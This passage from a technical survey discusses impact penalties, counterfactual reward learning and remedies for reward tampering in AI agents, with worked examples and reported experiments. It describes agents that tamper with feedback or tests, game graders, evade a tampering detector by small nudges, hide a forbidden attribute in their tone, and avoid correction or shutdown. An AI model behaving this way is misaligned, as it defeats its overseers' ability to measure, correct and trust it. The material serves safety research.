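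Thornley's own example of this recklessness is an agent that can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if people leave it running. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely, which lowers expected earnings from $100 to $3, but the agent steals because it gets $1 more by stealing whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. This answers the objection for harms that people notice and can undo.

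Thornley also suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so that a robot will still avoid being hit by a car. Under this definition, the agent's run ends when it receives the signal, so it can't lengthen the run by continuing to operate afterward. It can still plan for the tiny chance that a signal people are about to send never arrives. If people try to cut its power without sending the signal, the agent has the same reason to prevent that as to avoid the car.

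## Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty

The shutdown objectives suppose that a button stays up or that the agent refuses an update. An impact penalty supposes something about the agent's own behaviour, usually that it does nothing. Designers use one to discourage side effects that they didn't think to list. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but nobody can write a separate penalty for every object it might break. The designers instead subtract an amount that grows with the difference between the actual world and a hypothetical one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

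r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between them and β sets the weight of the penalty. There are three standard baselines. At step t, they are:

```
Starting state            s′ = s_0         the state when the agent began

Never acted               s′ = s_t^(0)     the state now if the agent had done

nothing since the start

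Skipped its last action   s′ = s_t^(t−1)   the state now if the agent had acted as

it did until step t−1, then done nothing
```

The starting state actually occurred, so using it as a baseline requires no supposition. The other two baselines are counterfactuals, and they differ in when the supposition begins.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. A robot earns 1 for lifting it off. The robot loses 0.2 for each step on which the vase is safely off the belt in the actual world but not in the baseline world, or the reverse. Four steps remain, including the rescue.

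| Baseline | Keep the vase safe | Put it back to break |
|---|---|---|
| Never acted | 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Skipped its last action | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

If the robot had never acted, the vase would be on the belt or in pieces. The robot is therefore penalized 0.2 for every step the vase is safe, and it does best by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. Changing the penalty weight β doesn't help, because keeping the vase safe scores 1 − 4β and putting it back scores 1 − β, which is higher for every positive β.

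With the last-action baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the rescue only once. After that, standing still matches the baseline exactly, and putting the vase back would add another 0.2 to the penalty.

Offsetting could do much more harm than breaking a vase. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

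### Blocking changes made by others

The starting-state baseline has a different fault. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt does not change how quickly it gets there.

Suppose the customer would eat the dish after one step, and each of the three remaining steps adds 0.2 to the penalty if the dish's state differs from the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, letting the customer eat adds 0.6 and taking the dish away adds nothing, so the agent takes it. If the baseline is the world where the agent never acted, the customer eats there too, so letting the customer eat adds nothing and taking the dish away adds 0.6.

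*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that the agent gets only the part of its reward that concerns side effects. If any behaviour then scores higher than the default behaviour, the objective gives the agent a reason to interfere.

### Delayed effects

The last-action baseline can miss harm that takes time to appear. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, because skipping the most recent action wouldn't have saved it.

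The usual fix is to compare two forecasts, called inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing further. One starts from the state after the agent's action, and the other starts from the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped that action. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent receives the penalty for the damage when it puts the vase on the belt.

This still fails when the agent ought to undo something. Suppose an agent has to open the door of its house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The trip is worth 1, a broken vase is worth −0.8, and the effort of closing the door is worth −0.1.

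| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close it |
|---|---|---|
| Never acted | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Skipped its last action, with forecasts | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

With the last-action baseline, the agent receives the 0.8 penalty as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast has the agent doing nothing afterwards. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. If the penalty counts improvements as well as losses, closing the door adds another 0.8, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

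Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues distinguished desirable from undesirable offsetting by asking whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Keeping the vase safe is the robot's task, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. They therefore returned to the never-acted baseline, which allows all offsetting, and proposed rewarding the agent for as long as the task's result lasts. If the robot at the belt earns 0.25 for each of the four steps on which the vase is safe, keeping it is worth 4 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 0.2, and putting it back on the belt after one step is worth 0.05.

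Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that its result causes later. Second, many tasks have no single state that counts as finished. Third, an agent that earns reward for as long as the result lasts has a reason to avoid shutdown. If someone switches off the robot after the first step, both the reward and the penalty end, and the robot gets 0.05 instead of 0.2.

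Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead. The designers would forbid the agent to undo anything the graph shows to be a consequence of reaching the goal, and let it undo everything else. This protects the rescued vase and allows the agent to close the door, but the researchers leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the result with what would happen if it did nothing for that period. The agent could then close a door it had just opened, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago. They think reversals after a long delay are more dangerous, since people may have made decisions that rely on the change.

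### Measures of distance and the gridworld experiments

The simplest measure of distance asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead considers every possible state and averages the loss in how easily the agent can reach it:

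d = average over states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, 0 if it can't get there from s, and something in between if getting there takes time. For example, suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way, and ignore travel time. If a tenth of all states become unreachable when it pushes the box sideways and half when it pushes the box into a corner, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. The simpler measure gives 1 for both if neither push is reversible.

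Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces the states with a set of other goals and penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls it surprising that the penalty makes agents cautious but still effective even when the other goals are random.

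In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 was the failure each world was built to reveal. In the sushi world, agents with the starting-state baseline scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, while agents with either of the other baselines scored close to 1. In the vase world, the never-acted baseline led to offsetting under most measures, and the last-action baseline never did. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these two worlds, so a badly chosen baseline produced worse results than no penalty. The researchers also tuned the weight β using a score that the agents couldn't see. Designers couldn't tune it this way for harms they hadn't foreseen.

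In a further test, the agent could disable its off switch. With the never-acted baseline, agents disabled it if the measure counted only lost abilities, but not if it counted every change. An agent that stays on can do more than one that is switched off, and a measure of losses doesn't penalise that gain.

The 2020 method rewards the agent for remaining able to do future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible by default. If a goal takes n steps to reach from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline where the agent never acted, the agent's credit is γ^max(n, n′), where γ is slightly below 1. The credit can't exceed γ^n′, which is what the agent gets by doing nothing. So in a world without chance events, the agent can't gain future-task reward by interfering. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, n′ is infinite for any goal that needs the dish, so the agent gets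 no future-task reward for saving it.

In the experiments, an agent with this reward caused no side effects and never took the sushi. Without the baseline, it took the sushi in every episode. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent took the sushi 0.05 times per episode and caused between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects in the other worlds, where an agent without the reward caused between 1 and 3. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, which had only three boxes and three coins.

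### When doing nothing is a bad default

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. With the last-action baseline, the car would receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. The never-acted baseline avoids this if the car was parked when the agent started, but not if the agent took over from a human driver at speed. Forecasts have a similar weakness if they assume that the agent does nothing after its action. Lindner and colleagues note that a robot that jumps may not land properly in such a forecast.

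Doing nothing can also be wrong for moral reasons. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child. They used the last-action baseline and a penalty for lost attainable utility. In one world the vat blocked the shortest route, so an agent without the penalty smashed it and freed the person inside in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. In the baseline the vat is intact and the person is trapped, but the penalty counts only the damage to the vat. Adding a term for the other person's prospects raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

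Other recent work mostly replaces inaction with a more suitable default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the rate of harm relative to a reference action, which designers can specify or take from an existing policy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents, and one possible default is deferring to someone else.

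*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an AI adviser's influence against what the person would do without it. This human baseline is observable in principle, but it can change over time because people's unaided skills decline when they stop using them. The measured influence of the same advice could therefore be quite different depending on whether the baseline was measured before deployment or years later.

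### Which kind of counterfactual "does nothing" is

The experiments above intervene on the agent's action, setting it to "do nothing" and leaving the rest of the world as it was. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this intervention explicit for agents that make payments or write to databases. It compares the effects of do(a) on payment and database records with the effects of a null action.

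A designer without a causal model might use conditioning, which means looking at what happened on days when the agent was idle. But an idle machine is often a sign that something is wrong, such as a fault in the machine or a problem that led people to switch it off.

Suppose a warehouse robot is idle on 2% of days, half of them because of a power cut that also spoils the food in a cold store, and half for routine maintenance. On a working day, the robot can take a careful route that leaves the food alone or an equally quick one that spoils it half the time. The penalty is the difference between the chance of spoiled food on the route the robot takes and the chance in the baseline.

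| Baseline | Chance of spoiled food | Penalty, careful route | Penalty, other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on an idle robot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervening to make it idle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Conditioning makes the robot choose the harmful route, because that route matches the days when the power failed. If the designers used only idle days with the power on, the baseline would be 0 and the robot would choose the careful route. This correction requires them to know and record everything that both stops the robot and affects the food.

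Defining the baseline by an intervention doesn't settle which facts stay fixed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase on one day in ten. Suppose today is one of those days. If the baseline averages over all days, the vase has a 0.1 chance of being broken, so the penalty is 0.9 for letting the person break it and only 0.1 for stopping them. If the baseline keeps today's facts, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so the penalty is 0 for letting the person break it and 1 for stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues want the second version, but they don't know how to calculate it outside a simulator, where one can rerun the same random events.

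The last-action baseline makes this easier because it starts from the present, when the person may already be visible. Naiff and Goel make the related point that comparing a future action with future inaction takes only causal prediction, while working out what would have happened "if I had never acted" requires reasoning about a past that didn't happen.

Keeping every fact fixed is a problem in chaotic systems such as the weather, where even a small movement eventually changes almost everything. Every action then appears to have an enormous impact, so the agent either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, so that unpredictable differences average out. In the vase example, though, an agent could then stop the person every time and break the vase itself on one day in ten. The probability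 of a broken vase would match the baseline, so the penalty would be zero.

### Switching the AI on by a random event

The idea of comparing probabilities comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. This differs from a world in which the AI is on but inactive, because people may react to an AI that is on even if it does nothing.

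To give that world a definite probability, they send the "on" signal through a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives. The penalty is

R = max over w of |P(w | X) − P(w | not X)|

where each w is a combination of values for millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave all of these undisturbed.

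The formula uses conditioning, but Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that a causal supposition might be better. The two give the same result as long as nothing else influences both the gas and the facts, because a blocked signal then isn't evidence of a power cut or a worried operator. The same is true of the rare signal failures used for shutdown.

However, the event still affects what people do. When they find that the AI hasn't started, they will probably try again. If they succeed in 90% of cases, anything the AI would be certain to do also has a probability of 0.9 in the baseline, and a change that should receive a penalty of 1 receives only 0.1. Defining the baseline by intervention gives the same result, because the restart is a consequence of the blocked signal. People might also conclude from such an improbable event that their whole understanding of the world is wrong,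 and behave strangely.

Armstrong's post *humans get different counterfactuals* proposes adding a new gate before the original one to deal with both reactions. The new gate blocks the signal one time in a hundred, while the original might block it one time in a million. People can't tell which gate blocked the signal, so when the AI fails to start, they are about 99.99% sure that it was the new one. They can plan for this ordinary event, perhaps by agreeing in advance not to try again. The AI uses only the original gate to define its baseline, but the people in that baseline behave as if the new gate had blocked the signal.

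A penalty on all large effects also rules out large benefits, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, each with an objective that counts only the rare case where the other is off. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser, and the other supplies the vertical one. If the other AI is off, the laser lacks a coordinate and misses, so giving the correct number has almost no impact. In reality, both are nearly always on and the laser hits. This works only if neither AI can observe that the other is running. The same reasoning is dangerous when copies of an AI are ready to do each other's work, because each can then count its own impact as almost nothing.

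### Failures of timing and failures of kind

One can apply the attribution test to the baseline's timing as well as to the kind of counterfactual.

| Failure | Changing the timing | Changing the kind of counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the customer's sushi | cured by either inaction baseline | no counterfactual to change |
| Putting the vase back | cured by the last-action baseline | no effect |
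| Leaving the door open | cured by the never-acted baseline | no effect |
| Spoiling the food | no effect | cured by intervention |
| Ignoring spilled coffee | cured only if the car began parked | no effect |
| People restarting the AI | helps if the pause is too short to notice | no effect |

The vase and door examples have no hidden common cause, so conditioning on the agent being idle gives the same baseline as making it idle. Because the two examples need opposite timings, neither inaction baseline is right for every task. In the warehouse, by contrast, an idle robot is equally strong evidence of a power cut whether it has been idle all day or for a single step.

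Some failures can occur with any baseline. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent that isn't subject to the limit. The first agent can also persuade a person to act for it. The penalty measures only what the first agent could achieve by itself, so it may miss most of the power the agent has created.

The agent also uses its own model of the world to calculate the baseline and the distance from it. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent could lower the penalty by changing that model until its actions appear harmless. They consider this incentive stronger than the usual incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because once the model shows little impact, the agent can pursue its goal in the real world without being penalized.

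## Choosing which feedback defines the reward

An agent with an impact penalty could lower that penalty by changing its own model of the world. An agent that learns its reward from people could also change what those people say. Both are forms of reward tampering, which means gaining reward by changing the process that determines or reports it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational plan for any agent that seriously tries to maximise reward. The prospect of tampering later would also give the agent a reason to deceive people now and to avoid shutdown.

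One response is to define the reward by feedback that the agent can't improve, such as what people would have said if the agent hadn't influenced them.

### Tea or coffee

A person wants tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. The best tea the agent can make is worth 5, the best coffee is worth 10, and the wrong drink is worth 0. The agent can first ask a neutral question, which the person answers truthfully, or a leading question, which always produces the answer "coffee".

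| What defines the reward | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answer | 6.5 | 10 |
| The person's wish, with the answer as evidence | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| What the person would have said to a neutral question | 6.5 | 3.5 |

After a neutral question, the agent serves the right drink every time, which is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. If the answer defines the reward, the leading question lets the agent serve coffee and collect 10 every time, although seven people in ten wanted tea. In the other two rows, the agent learns nothing from the leading question, so it does best to serve tea, which is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 3 for coffee.

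The objective in the first row contains no counterfactual. The leading question causes the answer, so the agent prefers that question whether it evaluates its options by conditioning, by intervention or by a logical counterfactual.

The objectives in the second and third rows require different knowledge. An agent that treats the answer as evidence needs a model of how people's wishes affect their answers. If it wrongly believes that people answer leading questions truthfully, it will serve coffee to everyone. An agent with the third objective only has to predict what people say to neutral questions, but if they politely ask for whatever is easiest, it will serve them that even if they would prefer something else.

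The third objective also has to hold this person's wish fixed. If it averages over everyone who might have answered, the reward always gives tea a weight of 70% and coffee 30%. The agent then serves tea even to someone who has just asked for coffee, and it has no reason to ask what the person wants.

Conditioning on past records is misleading here for the same reason as in the warehouse. Suppose the agent used to ask the neutral question to 80% of the people who wanted coffee but only 20% of those who wanted tea. Then 63% of the recorded answers are "coffee". If the designers use these records to estimate what a person would have said, serving coffee without asking appears to be worth 6.3. Asking, which costs 0.5, is worth only 6, so the agent stops asking. If the designers instead intervene on the question, the chance of coffee stays at 30%, so not asking is worth 3.5 and the agent asks.

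Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference* compares learning with the compensation used for shutdown. Suppose the agent starts with tea as its reward and expects to earn 5. If an answer changes the reward to coffee, compensation subtracts 5 from the 10 it can now earn. Both questions are worth 5, and so is asking nothing. The agent has no reason to steer the person's answer, but it also wouldn't give up even 0.1 of reward to find out what they want. An agent that treats answers as evidence would give up as much as 3.

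### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state two conditions that a learning process should meet. They describe the process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows:

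Σ P(h | policy) · P(R | h) · R, summed over h and R, doesn't depend on the policy

This has to hold from every point in the agent's history, not only at the start. In the first row of the table, the neutral question gives an expected reward function of 0.7 × tea + 0.3 × coffee, and the leading question gives coffee alone, so the process is riggable.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that gives less reward than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the leading question reduces the reward by 1, whichever drink the person wants. Serving coffee without asking is then better by 1 than asking it and then serving coffee, whether the reward is for tea or for coffee. The agent still asks, because coffee is rewarded only after the person gives the answer the question prompts, and it expects a reward of 9 from doing so. Armstrong and colleagues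 prove that an unriggable process never causes this loss, and that any riggable process would under some relabelling of its reward functions.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that facts about the environment μ determine the reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over μ

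Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose the agent can replace the person's answer with a random draw that gives "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. The expected reward function doesn't change, so the process is unriggable. The agent expects a reward of 6.5 from either method, so it will use the draw if asking reduces its reward even slightly. But the draw matches the person's wish only 58% of the time, so the drinks are worth an average of 0.49 × 5 + 0.09 × 10 = 3.35 to the person.

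The process is influenceable because no fact about the environment determines the reward. If someone wants coffee on a day when the draw would come up "tea", the reward is for coffee if the agent asks and for tea if it uses the draw. A comment on a post by Armstrong compares unriggability and uninfluenceability to measures of a treatment's effect. The agent's choice has no effect on the reward function on average if the process is unriggable, and no effect in any individual case if it is uninfluenceable.

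Armstrong and colleagues give a more striking example, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

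They also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable process. That behaviour can still be bad, because the matching reward functions can be very odd. In one of their examples, a child learns its career goal by asking either parent. When both parents would say "banker", the matching reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

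A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If the designers instead specify the function someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, a message the agent writes gives it no information about the reward.

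Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a gridworld based on the career example. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the score. The mother is two squares away and the father one. The standard agent takes its goal from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would have said. The scores below treat her answer as correct.

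| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money: 9.5 | takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money: −0.1 | takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father: 2.45 | asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the first two rows, the agents already know what the parents would say. In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because its reward is an equal mix of the banker and doctor rewards until it hears an answer, so it values taking the money at 4.9.

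These conditions are hard to combine with human control. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires the designers to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Judging the future by the present reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, either by rewriting its code or by corrupting the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, so that an intact function scores false information. For example, a self-driving car tampers with inputs if it exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived. Neither kind includes gaming, where the agent finds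 behaviour that a badly written reward function scores highly.

For tampering with the function, one remedy changes which function scores the future. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, Θ_t the reward function in force at that step, and k the step at which the agent is choosing:

```
Ordinary agent:           sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps t
Current reward function:  sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t
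```

The second agent gains nothing from having a function that gives higher scores tomorrow, because it evaluates the result with today's function. But its behaviour also depends on how it predicts its own later actions. It can account for how a changed function would change those actions, or it can plan as if it will follow today's function throughout. This choice is part of how the agent predicts outcomes, not part of its objective.

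Suppose today's reward function gives 5 for tea and 0 for coffee. This afternoon, a person may correct it to give 0 for tea and 10 for coffee.

| Agent | Afternoon without the correction | Afternoon with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 10 |
| Current function, plans for its change | 5 | 0 |
| Current function, ignores its change | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary agent would bring about the correction even if the person really wanted tea. The agent that plans for the change would give up almost 5 to avoid the person. The agent that ignores the change does neither, but it shares two faults with the shutdown agents that planned as if no press would come. It wouldn't give up anything to keep correction possible, and it would invest in better tea even when a correction to coffee is likely. It may also alter its reward function by accident, since it gains nothing by protecting that function. *The Veto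 Variable* (2026) traces this risk to a 2016 analysis of agents that can modify themselves.

Everitt and colleagues compare these agents with two that learn a reward they cannot influence. The first treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed wish. The second uses counterfactual reward, the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy.

| Design | What it supposes | What stays fixed | Incentive removed | Incentive that remains |
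|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current function, plans for its change | today's function scores the future | today's function | to make the function more generous | to prevent correction |
| Current function, ignores its change | the same, and later actions follow today's function | today's function | to change the function or prevent correction | none over the function, so none to keep correction possible |
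| Feedback as evidence | nothing, since the reward is a real wish | the wish | to make people ask for something easier | to get more information |
| Counterfactual reward | the agent had followed the safe policy | the people and how they give feedback | to change what people say | to learn what they would have said |

In the main example, a robot should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a person corrects this if the robot passes by. The robot can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. The ordinary agent sets the function to reward both objects and collects both. The agent that plans for the change avoids the person and collects rocks. The agent that ignores the change when planning passes the person on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds. The agent that treats feedback as evidence goes to the person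 as soon as possible, and the counterfactual agent predicts the correction without needing to receive it.

An incentive to get information is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate people by force. Both learning agents can also ignore useful corrections. The first ignores a correction if its model of people wrongly implies that the correction is uninformative. The second ignores any correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For example, the safe policy might be to stand by the kettle and ask neutral questions. If the agent instead floods the kitchen, an order to stop making drinks doesn't affect its reward, because nobody would have given that order to an agent that stood by the kettle.

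To deal with this, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns an uninfluenceable reward but ignores any future change to the learning process when planning. People could then replace a faulty learning process with one that follows their latest instructions, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

All these results assume that the reward function or the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

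None of the four designs prevents tampering with inputs. In another version of the example, the robot can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is to score what the agent believes instead of what the camera shows, since an agent that has covered its lens still knows where the diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Training can also change how the agent represents its beliefs, so the agent again has to either plan for such changes or ignore them. If it plans for them, it may have a reason to prevent improvements to its model of the world.

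Seven years later, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the current-reward idea into a practical training method. When the agent has a surprising experience, the method forecasts how the agent's behaviour would develop with and without learning from it. The method then scores both forecasts using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robots, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the false reward.

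The method needs some initial data without any exploits. In the gridworld where the researchers varied the amount, 300 training steps were enough, but without any initial data the agent did no better than an ordinary one. Freezing the reward estimate after this initial training matched the true-reward agents in five of the seven tasks, so the clean data provided much of the protection. The method also shares a drawback with the agent that avoids the person. If the initial estimate favours tea, an experience that would teach the agent to serve coffee lowers the current score, so the method would reject a genuine correction along with a false one.

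### Decoupled approval

In ordinary training, the agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, and that action may already have corrupted the feedback. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step, carries out one, and asks a person to rate the other. It learns only from the rating. The rating covers the action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximises approval one step at a time.

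Suppose making a drink deserves a rating of 1, and tampering with the rating screen deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and making a drink scores 1. With decoupling, if the agent carries out the tampering with probability q, the average rating is 1 + 10q for making a drink and 10q for tampering, so making a drink scores 1 higher for any q.

The person rates an action by supposing that the agent takes it, though the agent may not have done so. The state of the world stays fixed under this supposition. The agent draws the rated action and the action it carries out independently, so the second is no evidence about the first. Conditioning and intervention therefore give the same result. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that training then favours the actions people approve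 of, provided that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount.

That condition is strong. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering itself. Its average rating is still 10q, but the average rating for making a drink is now 1, so training favours tampering once the agent does it more than 10% of the time. Below that rate, training still discourages it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling often works for this reason even when their assumption fails. A leading question that makes people rate coffee above tea isn't a uniform shift either, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

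They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
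| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sighted optimisation, which remove the incentive to create later opportunities to tamper. An agent rated on its own actions still tampered when it came across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with nothing to gain from the blocks. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The ratings came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test what happens when human approval is mistaken.

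The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, in which penalties prevented the exploits a monitor detected but the models still learned the ones it missed.

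Decoupled approval gives the agent no incentive to protect the feedback. An agent that maximises each step's approval gains nothing by preserving people's ability to correct it later, unless they approve of the steps this requires.

### Tampering and remedies in current models

Studies of coding models often measure tampering and gaming together. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives an agent five tests, one of which contradicts the task's specification, and tells it not to edit the test file. The agent cheats if it edits the file, which is tampering, or if it writes a special case to pass the faulty test, which is gaming.

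*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts gaming and tampering separately for eight models. Under one condition, the models gamed the tests by hard-coding answers in 32 of 360 attempts and tampered with the test file in 22. Under the condition with the least cheating, hard-coding fell to 4 attempts but tampering only to 15. So current models tamper with their tests, in roughly 4% to 6% of attempts here, and measures that prevent most gaming may leave most of the tampering.

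Gaming can be much more common on hard problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model it tested tried to look up the answer instead of working it out, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. It didn't test any GPT models. These counts don't show whether training has taught the models to pursue reward as such.

Few studies have tested the remedies on language models. The closest to such a test is probably *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). Their method also maximises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later. They prove that the agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards but still has one over the current state, reward and approval, so it could still mislead the overseer about the step it is taking.

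*MONA* reports an experiment that trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model well behind today's, to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passes them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, so its measured reward was high and its code was poor. With the paper's method, the measured reward was lower but the code did better on separate, thorough tests. Both versions received the same feedback. The method doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs.

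One variant resembles decoupled approval. A model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality. A frozen copy of the model then made the loan decision, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The frozen copy couldn't learn to cooperate, but the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions followed the tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

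*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains language models with a method related to counterfactual reward. It rewards a reply for staying close to the one the model gives when it sees the same evidence without pressure from the user. This counterfactual removes the user's influence on the model, whereas in the tea and coffee problem the designers need to remove the model's influence on the user.

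## Leaving some causal paths out of the objective

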